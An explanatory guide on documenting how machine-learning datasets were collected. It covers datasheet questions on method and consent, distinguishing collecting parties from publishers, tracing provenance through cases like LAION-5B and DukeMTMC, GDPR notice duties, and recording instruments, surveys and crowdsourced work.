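# Documenting How AI Datasets Were Collected: Methods, Consent and the Collecting Party

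## What a collection record says and who relies on it

A machine learning dataset is a body of data that someone has put together, usually to train or test a model. A collection record is the part of the dataset's documentation that covers how the data was collected, who collected it, and whether the people concerned agreed. It can be a few lines on a download page or several pages of an appendix. Most people who use a dataset had no part in making it, so the record is often their only account of how the data was collected.

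Each of these facts, starting with the method, can settle a practical decision. In July 2026 Kaggle, a website where people share datasets, removed a folder of face images that researchers had used to train algorithms to detect stroke. The folder came with no information on provenance and no confirmed diagnoses. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, it contained pictures of people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that stroke does not cause, and of celebrities in films and on the red carpet. Kaggle removed the folder on intellectual property grounds. A research team must decide earlier whether to train a medical model on faces that nobody can trace to a clinic, and the lack of a recorded collection method is reason enough not to.

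Concerns about consent led one company to delete facial-recognition models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that in April 2026 the American company Clarifai certified to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deleted about three million photographs of people who used the dating site OkCupid, along with the models it had trained on them. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* says the FTC alleged that OkCupid had shared users' information with a facial-recognition company despite promising to protect their privacy. Nobody accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, but it still deleted the models, more than a decade after it received the photographs.

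The collector's identity is at issue in a German copyright case. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit association, for downloading a preview of one of his pictures while building its free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. German law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected in machine-readable form. Research organisations with non-commercial purposes have a wider permission, which rights holders cannot opt out of, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026). The Hamburg appeal court held in December 2025 that LAION could rely on both permissions. A company making the same download could have relied only on the first. The Federal Court of Justice heard the photographer's further appeal in September 2026 and is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training*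 (2026). Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) adds that the judges may first have to refer questions to the European Court of Justice.

### The basic terms

*Provenance* is where data came from and what has happened to it since. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces the court's press release on the LAION case, which describes the provenance of LAION's dataset. LAION took web addresses and image descriptions from an existing American dataset, downloaded the images in the second half of 2021, used software to check whether each description fitted its image, and dropped the poor matches. It kept the address and description of each remaining image. The dataset therefore contains no images, only *metadata*, or data about other data. A collection record is also metadata, but it describes the dataset as a whole.

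The *collecting party* is the person or organisation that first gathered the data, directly or through contractors. The *publisher* is whoever releases the dataset. LAION did the downloading for the dataset it published, but someone else had gathered the web addresses, so there are two answers to who collected the data.

A *licence* is permission from a rights holder to use a work. LAION had no licence from the photographer or his agency, so it needed the statutory exceptions. A licence does not cover the person in the picture. Data is *personal data* if someone can identify a person from it, directly or by combining it with other data, and that person is the *data subject*. *Consent* is a data subject's informed agreement to stated uses of their data. A stock photograph can therefore come with a valid licence from the photographer but no consent from the person pictured. A *legal basis*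 is the ground on which data protection law allows someone to use personal data. Consent is one of several such grounds, so a record that lists no consent does not by itself show a breach.

### Where the practice came from

An electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should have a datasheet too. The first draft went online in March 2018, and *Communications of the ACM* published the journal version in December 2021.

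The parallel with electronics goes somewhat beyond the name. In a fuller version of the paper from January 2020, Gebru and colleagues pointed out that one idealised mathematical model describes every type of capacitor, but real capacitors differ from it in small ways that are harmless in one circuit and serious in another. Buyers need to know about these differences because the manufacturer cannot know which circuit a capacitor will be used in. Gebru and colleagues also drew a parallel with medicine, where the mistreatment of people who had never consented led to clinical trial standards that require researchers to tell participants a drug is experimental and get their agreement. The questions about consent owe more to this history than to electronics.

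The authors revised their questions over roughly two years. They tested them on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, then tried them with product teams at two large American technology companies, and then had lawyers read them. The resulting changes still shape collection records. Product teams tended to skip a separate section on law and ethics, so the authors moved its questions to the stages of work where they arise. On the lawyers' advice, they stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked factual questions whose answers bear on compliance but do not require an engineer to give a legal opinion.

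### The questions on collection

In the journal version, eleven questions deal with the collection process. Six apply to any dataset. Gebru and colleagues begin with how the creators acquired the data for each instance, meaning each single item: did they observe it directly, did people report it about themselves, or did someone infer it, as when a model guesses a person's age? If people reported it or someone inferred it, the creators should also explain how they checked it. Then come:

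- the mechanism (a sensor, a program, a person choosing by hand) and how the creators validated it
- the sampling strategy, if the dataset is a sample of something larger
- who did the collecting, and what they were paid
- the period of collection, and whether it matches the period when the material itself came into being, since a crawl made last month may bring in old news articles
- any ethical review, with its outcome

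Five more questions apply when the dataset relates to people, which the authors take to include any text that people wrote. Did the creators get the data from the individuals themselves or through a third party, such as a website? Did they notify those individuals? Did the individuals consent? Could they withdraw consent later, or for certain uses? Has anyone analysed the dataset's likely impact on them?

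Several of these are yes/no questions, but each comes with a request that discourages a one-word answer. After asking about consent, the authors ask the creators to describe how they requested it and how people gave it, and to reproduce or link to the exact language people agreed to. The authors say they reworded the questions after working with product teams, so that creators would provide sufficient information. The case for this is strongest with consent, because "yes" doesn't tell a later user what people agreed to.

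The wording of some 2026 datasheets helps readers judge whether their own use is allowed. *ASD-FEAT* (2026) describes a dataset for predicting autism risk from videos of infants. It reports that structured three-minute play sessions were recorded during clinical visits with stationary cameras and synchronised microphones, and that a parent or guardian of every child gave written consent, including for secondary research use of the features derived from the video. A university group can infer that the consent probably covers its project, but a company planning a commercial screening product should ask before using the data.

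*AMPLIFAI* (2026), a set of liver scans that draws on four public datasets, answers the same question with "Please refer to each source dataset's publication for further details," which leaves the reader with four papers to look up. *MONET* (2026), a collection of images and captions from existing open datasets, says more directly, "Consent was not collected by us," but leaves open whether anyone who handled the data earlier asked for it. The question's wording does prevent a bare "yes", but it cannot supply facts that the publisher never obtained.

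### Microsoft's shorter version

Eleven questions on collection alone, in a much longer questionnaire, are a lot to ask of a busy team. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) covers practitioners at a single large technology company.

Heger and colleagues asked fourteen practitioners to answer the full list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them before and after. Participants were unsure how much detail to give, and typically did not ask colleagues when they were stuck. They found it hard to write for someone who had never seen the data. They also cared more about whether they had approval to use a dataset than about whether they should use it. The researchers caution against reading their study as an evaluation of the *Datasheets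 for Datasets* framework, because they used its questions only as an exercise and gave participants all of them at once in a Word document, without the guidance on when to answer each.

Microsoft's *Aether Data Documentation Template* (2022), which the company's Aether Transparency Working Group adapted from the datasheet questions, is meant to meet such needs. Three of its 31 questions cover most of the collection record. Question 9 covers the procedures and instruments used and who collected the data (contractors, for example). Question 10 covers the steps the team took to collect responsibly, such as how it recruited and paid people. For Question 11, the team describes its procedure for getting explicit consent, or for letting people revoke it, and includes the language it used. A team that did not get explicit consent instead describes how it notified people and includes the language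 of the notice.

The condensed form keeps the requirement to give the actual wording, which is the part most worth keeping. But it has no explicit question about whether the data came from the people themselves or through a third party, which was the central issue in the OkCupid affair. The template has a line for the timeframe a static dataset covers, but none for the dates of collection. Those dates mattered in the LAION case because the Hamburg court considered whether the agency's objection was machine-readable in the second half of 2021, when the download took place. A team using the template would do well to add the data's source and collection dates under question 9.

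### Who reads the record

Microsoft advises writing for someone completely unfamiliar with the dataset who has to decide whether and how to use it responsibly. Several kinds of readers fit that description, and they look for different information.

A model developer wants to know whether the data suits the task. Heger and colleagues recall a model that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had picked up on metal tokens that each hospital placed in its scans. Pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the tokens predicted the disease well until the model was used on scans from a new hospital. A developer who knows which hospitals supplied the scans, and how each one made them, has a chance of suspecting this problem. Developers also pass their mistakes on to others. Dominy (2026), in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, describes how an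 unvalidated open dataset got into the medical literature, and suggests that enforced provenance systems could help keep bad data out.

An auditor, who examines a model or system on someone else's behalf, needs statements they can check: the version of the dataset, the text of the consent form, the outcome of the ethical review and a link to it. Gebru and colleagues stated in 2020 that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains, so an auditor treats it as a list of claims to test.

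Conference reviewers have less time and a narrower job. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, tells reviewers of dataset papers to scrutinise how the data was collected and curated, to report empty or placeholder text, and to refer a paper for ethics review if they cannot judge whether the collection respected privacy and consent. Its checklist for authors, included in *HABIT* (2026), a paper on a robot-training dataset, calls for a discussion of whether and how they obtained consent. From 2026, authors must also supply some of this information in machine-readable form (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, 2026).

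A regulator compares what an organisation told people with what it did. In the OkCupid case, that meant comparing privacy promises with a transfer of photographs. The useful entries in a collection record are therefore the exact notice, its date, and the name of everyone who received the data. Legal duties differ by country, but this comparison needs the same facts everywhere. Knowing that regulators make it also gives some collectors a reason to record little. The Partnership on AI, which develops guidance on responsible AI practice, observes that good documentation can help a company show that it obeyed privacy law but could also be disclosed in litigation.

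Data subjects have the most personal stake in the record, though they may never open it. Judging by the Partnership on AI's guidance, they would look for whether people knew everything the collector was gathering about them, could refuse without penalty, and could reasonably understand where the data would end up. Under the same guidance, a collector who decides that consent is unnecessary should record why. Data subjects also need to know how to be removed from the dataset. The *AMPLIFAI* datasheet states that there is no mechanism for removing a patient.

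### When to write it

Gebru and colleagues recommend reading the questions before collecting anything, then answering those on collection once it is complete, those on cleaning and labelling after those tasks, and those on distribution before release. Reading the questions early gives a team time to change its plans. A team that sees the question about revoking consent while drafting the consent form can add a way to withdraw, whereas a team that first sees it a week before publication can only report that there isn't one. For this reason, Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate the process, though the practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted as much automation as possible. Dates and file counts seem safe to automate, but the team has to reflect on whom to ask and for what.

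Microsoft advises starting even earlier, when the team first draws up specifications for the data, and keeping the record up to date, with a separate version for each version of the dataset if necessary. Old copies of a dataset stay in circulation, and a record that describes the current release may be wrong about them.

A collection record is worth writing even if it is late. When Gebru and colleagues prepared a datasheet for the film-review dataset, which other researchers had made in 2004, they could not find every answer in the surviving documentation. They marked the missing answers as unknown, and they advise others to answer what they can rather than abandon the datasheet. From an entry marked unknown, the next user learns that someone has already looked for that fact without success.

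## Establishing who collected the data and who published it

The "source" of a dataset can mean the photographer who took a picture, the website that displayed it, the organisation that crawled the website, or the person who uploaded the finished files. If a record gives only one name under "source", a reader with a question about the cameras or the consent form cannot tell whether that party is the right one to ask.

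### The roles behind the word "source"

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, and distinguished eleven roles. Four relate to the original web content: the data subject, the copyright owner, the uploader and the site host. A web archiver, a curator, an annotator and a distributor then make and release the dataset. The rest are the people who use the dataset, those who use a resulting model, and those the model makes decisions about. One party can fill several roles. For example, CommonPool's curators were also its annotators, because they used detection software to mark the faces in the pictures.

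This scheme suits scraped data. Commissioned data, such as recordings of paid volunteers, often involves a contractor as well, and sometimes a vendor who resells the data. The table covers both cases, up to release.

| Role | What they did | What they know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Original author | Took the photograph, wrote the text or made the recording | When and why they made it, often who is in it |
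| Uploader and site host | Put the item online and kept it there | The site's terms, and whether the item has since come down |
| Collecting party | First gathered the items into a body of data | Method, dates, notices, consent |
| Contractor or crowdworker | Did the gathering on someone's instructions | How the work went in practice |
| Data vendor | Sold or licensed the data | Its contracts with suppliers and buyers |
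| Curator | Selected, filtered or combined items | The selection rules and what they removed |
| Publisher | Released the dataset under its own name | The version and the terms of release |
| Hosting platform | Stores and serves the files | Account names, upload dates, download counts |

The web address of scraped data is a poor guide to its author. In a random sample of CommonPool, Hong and colleagues matched 168 résumés to real people with an online presence. More than a hundred came from two domains, bing.net and pinimg.com, which serve copies of images from elsewhere. Such an address identifies a server that holds a copy, and the job-seeker may well not have chosen that site.

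### Tracing the data back from a download page

*P-DukeMTMC-reID* (2024) is an entry in the catalogue of TIB, a German science library. It describes a benchmark of pedestrian images for testing whether software can recognise the same person in different pictures. The entry lists Zheng, Zheng and Yang as authors, "TIB" as publisher and "No Organization" as institution. None of these details identifies who collected the images, but a reader can find out by working backwards from the entry.

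1. Copy down every name and date on the page and assign each to a role. TIB runs the catalogue. The three names in the author field are only a lead, because a catalogue can credit the wrong people. The date, 2 December 2024, is the day the catalogue entry came into being, and reveals nothing about when anyone filmed the pedestrians.
2. Follow the links to the home page and the paper, and find the sentence on where the images came from. Confirm who made the dataset, too: Zhuo and colleagues introduced this benchmark in *Occluded Person Re-identification* (2018), whereas the authors in TIB's entry made the older dataset on which it builds. Blog posts are worth checking as well. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which describes an automated system for this kind of tracing, found provenance details scattered over papers, repository pages and technical blogs.
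3. For each parent dataset, note how the new one derives from it. *Tracing the Roots* (2026), a study of the ancestry of 83 datasets for training language models, attaches this information to every link between two datasets, so that a reader can tell unchanged copying from other kinds of reuse. P-DukeMTMC-reID goes back to DukeMTMC-ReID, whose makers cropped it from a dataset called DukeMTMC.
4. Repeat this for each parent until you reach someone who gathered data from the world and not from another dataset. Here that is a group of researchers who recorded video on the campus of Duke University in North Carolina.
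5. Check whether the makers of each dataset along the way still stand by it. DukeMTMC's creators withdrew theirs in April 2019, more than five years before the catalogue entry.
6. Write to the contact address at each stage about whatever is still missing, and keep the replies with their dates.

The documentation is often too sparse to reach step 4. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 34.7% of 3,338 audited datasets had no README, the file in which creators normally describe their work. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) write in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* that the problem is especially acute for collections that bundle hundreds of datasets, where the original provenance is often lost.

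The remaining option is to compare the data itself. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, did this for datasets of problems with checkable answers, mostly mathematical, that are used to train language models. They inspected 30 to 50 items from each dataset by hand and removed formatting differences. Then they gave every question a digital fingerprint and went through the datasets in order of release to find where each question first appeared. For reworded questions, software proposed similar earlier ones and a person judged each match. When too many questions remained unmatched, the researchers looked for datasets they had missed and ran the comparison again. They traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million items to 20 original sources and labelled the rest unknown.

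That result is impressive, but maths problems are an easy case because many datasets copy the same ones almost word for word. Matching also finds the earliest appearance only among the datasets included in the search. The system in *OpenDataArena* keeps only datasets on Hugging Face from 2020 or later, so it would miss the Duke footage, released in 2016. Matching can show who had an item first, but not how they got it or whether anyone consented.

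### When the publisher did not collect the data

A publisher that took the data from someone else can vouch for where and when it got the data, which version it received, what it removed or added, and what checks it made. It cannot vouch for how the first collector recruited people, what instrument they used, what the consent form said or whether an ethics board approved the work, so it has to request those facts from its supplier. It should preferably get them as documents, because a consent form is better evidence than an email confirming that one existed. The best time to ask is before paying for the data or building on it, while the supplier still has a reason to answer.

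The record should separate what the publisher witnessed from what the supplier reported. "Participants gave written consent" reads as though the publisher witnessed it. If the publisher is relying on the supplier, the record can say "The supplier's datasheet of March 2024 states that participants gave written consent; we have not seen the form", so that readers can judge how far to rely on the claim. CDP Institute's *Why data provenance standards are essential for modern marketing success* (2024) explains that provenance standards from the Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, require the name of the legal entity responsible for creating the data, even when another organisation issued the dataset.

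"Unknown" needs the same care, because the bare word covers several situations:

- Nobody has looked. Write "not checked" instead.
- Someone looked and found nothing. Name the documents they searched.
- Someone asked and got no answer. Give the date and the address, as in "We wrote to the contact on 4 May 2026 and had no reply by 1 July."
- Nobody can find out. Explain why.

The datasheet for LAION-5B, the dataset in the German copyright case, has a good example of the last kind. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) state in *LAION-5B* that they filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022, but that the websites may hold older content and nobody can know for certain how far back it goes. This tells the reader when the data was filtered and why its age is uncertain. If only part of a dataset has an unknown origin, the publisher should state what share that is, as Huang and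 colleagues did.

### What European law requires when the data came from elsewhere

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets different rules for what a *controller* must tell people, depending on whether it collects their data directly from them or gets it elsewhere. The controller is the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 13 covers data collected directly from people, and Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere.

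Under Article 13, the controller must give notice when it collects the data. The notice covers the controller's identity, the purposes and legal basis, the recipients, the retention period, and the person's rights. The only exemption is for information the person already has. Article 14 requires much the same notice, plus the categories of data and their source, including whether that source was open to the public. The controller must send this notice within a reasonable period, at most a month. If it plans to pass the data to someone else, it must send the notice by the first disclosure, so a publisher that releases a dataset two weeks after buying it must send the notice within those two weeks.

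Which article applies depends on these roles. When a company hires a contractor to film volunteers, the contractor acts on its behalf, so the company is collecting data from the volunteers and Article 13 applies. If the company instead buys finished recordings from a vendor, Article 14 applies. Under the European regulators' guidelines on transparency, filming people counts as collecting data from them even if they don't actively provide any, so a campus camera needs a notice next to it.

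Notifying each person in a scraped dataset is nearly impossible. Hong and colleagues point out that a CommonPool user would have to inform millions of people worldwide. Article 14 makes an exception where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the controller must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. LAION published a general notice online, with an email address for removal requests, but people will only think to look for it if they already suspect they are in the dataset.

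Hong and colleagues also argue that an organisation that downloads such a dataset to train a model normally becomes a controller itself. If they are right, the organisation cannot rely on the publisher's notice for its own use. For personal data under the GDPR, the record should therefore state which article the publisher followed, when it gave notice and where the notice can be read, or which exemption it relied on and why.

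### LAION-5B as a chain

Several parties have some claim to be the collector of LAION-5B. People put pictures on websites, usually with *alt-text*, a short description for readers who cannot see the image. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008, gathered the pages and published them in roughly monthly snapshots. LAION's volunteers took the image addresses and alt-text from these snapshots. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, downloading the images took about 300 small cloud machines, and the OpenAI model used to match images with text eliminated about 90% of 50 billion images.

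The datasheet asks whether the authors collected the data from individuals or through third parties, and they answer that they retrieved it from Common Crawl. The image addresses did come from Common Crawl, but the paper's method section makes clear that the images came from the websites themselves. The difference matters in the German lawsuit, which concerned a download LAION made from a stock photo agency's site. The site prohibited automated downloading, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. A fuller answer would have named Common Crawl as the collector of the pages and LAION as the collector of the images.

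LAION distributes links rather than images, so each user has to download the images from the web. This makes each user a collecting party too, with their own download date and a somewhat different set of images. CommonPool works the same way, and when Hong and colleagues downloaded a sample of it in April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample failed. A company that trains on such a dataset should record when it downloaded the images, what software it used, and how many images it received.

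The companies at the end of the chain used the dataset to train image generators. LAION cut subsets from it, including one of 120 million images chosen for their looks, and Stable Diffusion was trained on several of them. Hong and colleagues report that Midjourney and Google's Imagen also used the dataset. LAION had strongly recommended academic use only, but its sponsors were Hugging Face, which also hosted the dataset, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. A funder isn't a collector, but readers will want to know that one of the funders had a use for the dataset.

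Responsibility becomes less clear along a chain like this. When someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them removed, one of LAION's authors replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators were "not hosting any of these images." LAION did not store the images, but it had selected the link, was giving it to anyone who asked, and could remove it. Its datasheet offers a form for such requests.

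The version matters as well. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the linked images. A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, was released in August 2024. A model developer who writes only "LAION" doesn't tell readers which of the two they used.

### What survives a retraction

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what happens to datasets after release. From a list of 54 datasets for recognising faces and people, they chose Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), one of the most cited, and the two most-cited datasets that their creators had withdrawn, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M. LFW dates from 2007, and its makers took the images from an earlier dataset of faces from Yahoo News articles. Microsoft researchers compiled MS-Celeb-1M, which contains about 10 million images of supposed celebrities,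 many of them fairly ordinary people who had not consented. DukeMTMC consists of campus footage of about 2,000 students and pedestrians, according to *Duke MTMC*, a page on Exposing.ai.

The researchers listed the derivatives of each dataset, including models trained on it, and used a literature search engine to find papers that cited the original or a derivative. They then drew a sample of these papers, and one of the researchers read each paper to see which data it used.

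| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Code repositories offering models trained on it | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC took them down in April 2019. Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in the papers they sampled from 2020. They had sampled a fifth of the papers citing each dataset, so the totals would be in the hundreds. Of the 73 DukeMTMC uses, 72 were through derived datasets, chiefly DukeMTMC-ReID. Of the 54 MS-Celeb-1M uses, 26 were through trained models and 17 through derived datasets. These figures show that taking down the originals had little effect on the copies. Some of the research probably began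 before the withdrawal, so researchers may not have knowingly ignored it.

The withdrawals were also hard to understand. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for recording outdoors and for releasing the data without protections, both of which broke the ethics board's guidelines. The dataset's website, however, simply disappeared. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over." Neither asked people to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, asked people to stop using it and to delete their copies. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard process for withdrawing a dataset.

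Conferences have since taken up some of the work. In 2020 a NeurIPS ethics panel recommended against allowing DukeMTMC in accepted papers, and the chair handling one submission made acceptance conditional on removing all results that used it. In *About Datasets*, a help page for conference authors, Kellenberger advises against using datasets withdrawn by their creators, such as DukeMTMC-ReID. A reviewer can apply such a rule only if the paper or the record names the parent dataset.

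### Naming the parent datasets

Peng and colleagues could not work out which dataset a paper had used in 42 of 446 cases because the paper did not name it clearly enough. Seven papers mentioned a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M without specifying which of the several versions they meant. Another cited DukeMTMC but gave image counts that exactly matched DukeMTMC-ReID.

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, a web form for the machine-readable part of a dataset's record, requires at least a stable web address for each parent dataset. The name, publishing organisation and licence are optional. Judging by the two withdrawn datasets, an address alone is not enough. In 2021, DukeMTMC's address returned an error and MS-Celeb-1M's led to filler text. A useful entry gives the parent's full name and version, a permanent identifier if there is one, the publisher, the date of download, and how the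 new dataset derives from it. It should also name the original collection from which the chain of datasets began, because most readers will not trace it themselves. It should include the licence too, though the parent's page may state it incorrectly.

Naming parent datasets also helps someone who withdraws a dataset find what others built on it. At present that is mostly impossible. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declare any training dataset. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that dataset cards describe single items without connecting them, and proposes signed, machine-checkable statements of what each item derives from. Until something like that exists, the maker of a derived dataset can at least tell the parent's publisher about it and check occasionally that the parent is still available.

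### The people who did the gathering

Naming an organisation as the collecting party leaves out the people who did the work. LAION's datasheet states briefly that they were unpaid open-source researchers and developers, with no crowdworkers. That may be nearly enough detail for a pipeline that ran on rented machines, but not for a dataset where people decide whom to approach, what to photograph or which recordings to discard.

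NeurIPS asks for human workers' institutional affiliations, language background and location. For crowdsourced work, it also asks for the platform, the criteria for admitting workers and the pay. As an example of why this matters, it says that if most annotators, the people who label data, are university-educated and live in the United States, Britain or Canada, their judgements of quality will reflect that. Similarly, when collectors photograph their own kitchens, the pictures will reflect the collectors' backgrounds.

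NeurIPS guidance asks for the prompting strategy when a language model generated the data, but oddly doesn't ask for the instructions given to human workers. A worker told to photograph "a typical breakfast" will send in different pictures from one told to photograph "a tidy breakfast table", so the record should include the full instructions and any changes made along the way. Pay is most informative as a rate per task, together with the typical time a task took and the workers' country, since two dollars a task could be generous or very low. The publisher should also state whether workers received anything for submissions it rejected.

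The sociologist Milagros Miceli and her co-authors Posada and Yang argue in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (2022) that talk of "bias" makes a social problem look like a defect in the data, and draws attention away from the companies and market pressures that shape what workers do. They want documentation to cover the conditions in which data is produced as well as the finished dataset. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues worked with data workers at two outsourcing companies, in Bulgaria and Argentina, and proposed designing documentation around the workers' needs.

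The argument is persuasive where a client writes the instructions and a contractor's staff carry them out, because a datasheet written by the client tends to present the client's choices as facts about the data. But the client usually controls the record and has little reason to publish an account of its own bargaining power. Workers who describe their conditions may also risk their jobs. A modest version is still practical, in which the documentation states who wrote the instructions, whether workers could question or change them, and what happened when they did.

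## Recording the methods and instruments of collection

A record that names the party that gathered the data should also describe what that party did. Many dataset papers do this incompletely. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked 602 dataset papers against a standard list of 30 facts. Over 90% discussed the dataset's limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the dates of collection, and fewer than 25% described missing data. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model judged 500 of the papers without human review, and some authors may have put the dates on a download page instead. The pattern is still believable, because authors can write about limitations when they draft the paper, but they can report dates and failures only if somebody noted them during collection.

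### Facts that every method needs

The *instrument* is whatever captured the data, such as a camera, a questionnaire, a web crawler or a generating model. The *sampling frame* is the set of people, pages or events from which the data could have come. Whatever the instrument, a reader needs these facts:

| Fact | What to write |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Make, model and version, including the software version |
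| Settings | Anything the collector could have set differently, such as resolution or question order |
| Sampling frame | The list or population, its size and its date |
| Selection rule | How the collector chose from the frame |
| Dates | When collection began and ended and, separately, when the material itself came into being |
| Place | Where collection happened, or where the material comes from |
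| Exclusions | What the collector dropped on purpose, why, and how many items |
| Refusals and failures | How many people said no, and what broke or went missing |
| Validation | How someone checked the instrument and the data, and what they found |

Collectors can easily forget to record the sampling frame, the list they sampled from, because they take it for granted. "We chose 400 shops at random" tells readers little without that list, since a register of companies will leave out most market stalls. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, want a person and a date recorded beside the criteria for including or excluding data. This record is useful when a team changes its criteria halfway through.

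Dates of collection and dates of creation get mixed up even in official guidance. The *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) covers the "responsible AI" fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. It includes a worked example for The Stack, a large collection of source code from GitHub. The collectors took the names of code repositories from activity logs for January 2015 to March 2022, and downloaded the files between November 2021 and June 2022. The specification defines the timeframe field as the start and end of the collection process, yet the example gives 1 January 2015 and 31 December 2022. The first date is the start of the activity logs and the second is six months after the last download, and neither reliably indicates when the code was written.

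The same example documents failures much better. The collectors had 220.92 million repository names, but only 137.36 million of the repositories were still public and accessible. Readers can calculate from these figures that well over a third were no longer available, so the dataset leans towards code that its owners chose to keep online.

Gaps within individual items also need an explanation. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a datasheet for clinical text that separates fields that don't exist for a type of note from fields that were left blank. For example, a doctor who saw no reason to ask about smoking may have left that field blank, which is different from using a form without the field.

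### Cameras and sensors

The entry for a camera or sensor should cover the device and its software, the resolution or sampling rate, where the device stood, what triggered it, and when someone last calibrated it. Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, reviewed 458 medical imaging tasks from research competitions and found that the median task used data from one centre and two devices. A model trained on data from so few devices can come to rely on a scanner's quirks, as the pneumonia model did with the hospitals' metal tokens, so the record should name each device.

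Suppose that a city council publishes StopCheck, an invented dataset about the state of its bus stops. A useless entry for the photographs would be "High-quality images from across the city." A usable one would be:

> Two council surveyors photographed bus stops from 3 March to 11 April 2025, between 07:00 and 17:00, with two iPhone 14 phones (standard camera app, automatic exposure, no flash). We drew 400 stops at random from the council's register of 1,912 stops, dated 1 February 2025. At each stop, the surveyors took one picture from across the road and one from three metres away. They skipped 14 stops closed for roadworks and 9 where they thought it unsafe to stand, leaving 377 stops and 754 images. A colleague revisited 40 stops and found one image filed under the wrong stop number, which we corrected.

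From the second entry, a reader can estimate what share of the city's stops have a broken shelter, because the sample is random and the sampling frame is known. The estimate may be slightly too low, since the nine unsafe stops are probably among the worst. Someone building a system for night buses will know that they need other data.

### Questionnaires and interviews

The essential fact to record about a questionnaire is the exact wording of each question, along with the answer options and the order. The language and the mode (paper, online, phone or face to face) also matter. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) reviews 421 studies that apply language software to students' evaluations of teaching. For 228 of them, the reviewers could not establish where the questionnaire came from, and 299 did not explicitly report how it was structured. "What should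 your lecturer improve?" will draw more complaints than "Any comments?". Anyone who reuses the answers without the questions can therefore easily mistake the effect of the wording for the students' mood.

StopCheck also includes a passenger survey. The useless entry is "Passenger survey on safety at bus stops." The usable one is:

> Interviewers read this question aloud in English or Polish: "How safe do you feel waiting at this stop after dark?" (very safe, fairly safe, fairly unsafe, very unsafe, I never wait here after dark). They approached every third person at 40 of the photographed stops, on weekdays from 5 to 16 May 2025, between 08:00 and 18:00. Of the 1,240 people they approached, 702 refused, 31 broke off and 507 finished. One translator wrote the Polish version, and nobody tested it.

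A reader can use this to calculate a completion rate of 41%, and to ask the same question in another city and compare the results. They can also see the main weakness, which is that the interviewers asked about darkness during the day. The interviews missed people who use the stop only at night and people too frightened to use it at all.

Interviews are harder to document because a good interviewer improvises. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo et al., 2026) describes the Socioscope, a study of farms, shops, restaurants and other organisations that deal with food. Its released data contains 686 cases from 31 countries and about 1,430 hours of recordings, all collected under one protocol. The researchers never alter an original and they log every later step, such as transcription and translation, so someone with access can trace a doubtful phrase back to the recording.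 They have documented over 700 cases, and they explain that the unreleased ones are still being processed. The full 55-page protocol is available on request, but depositing it with the data would be safer because requests tend to go unanswered once people change jobs.

### Crowdsourced tasks

When a team hires many people online to do small tasks, the instrument is the task page as the workers saw it, so the entry should include a screenshot of that page along with the instructions, platform and pay. It should also give the number of workers, any limit on how much one person could submit, and the rule for rejecting work.

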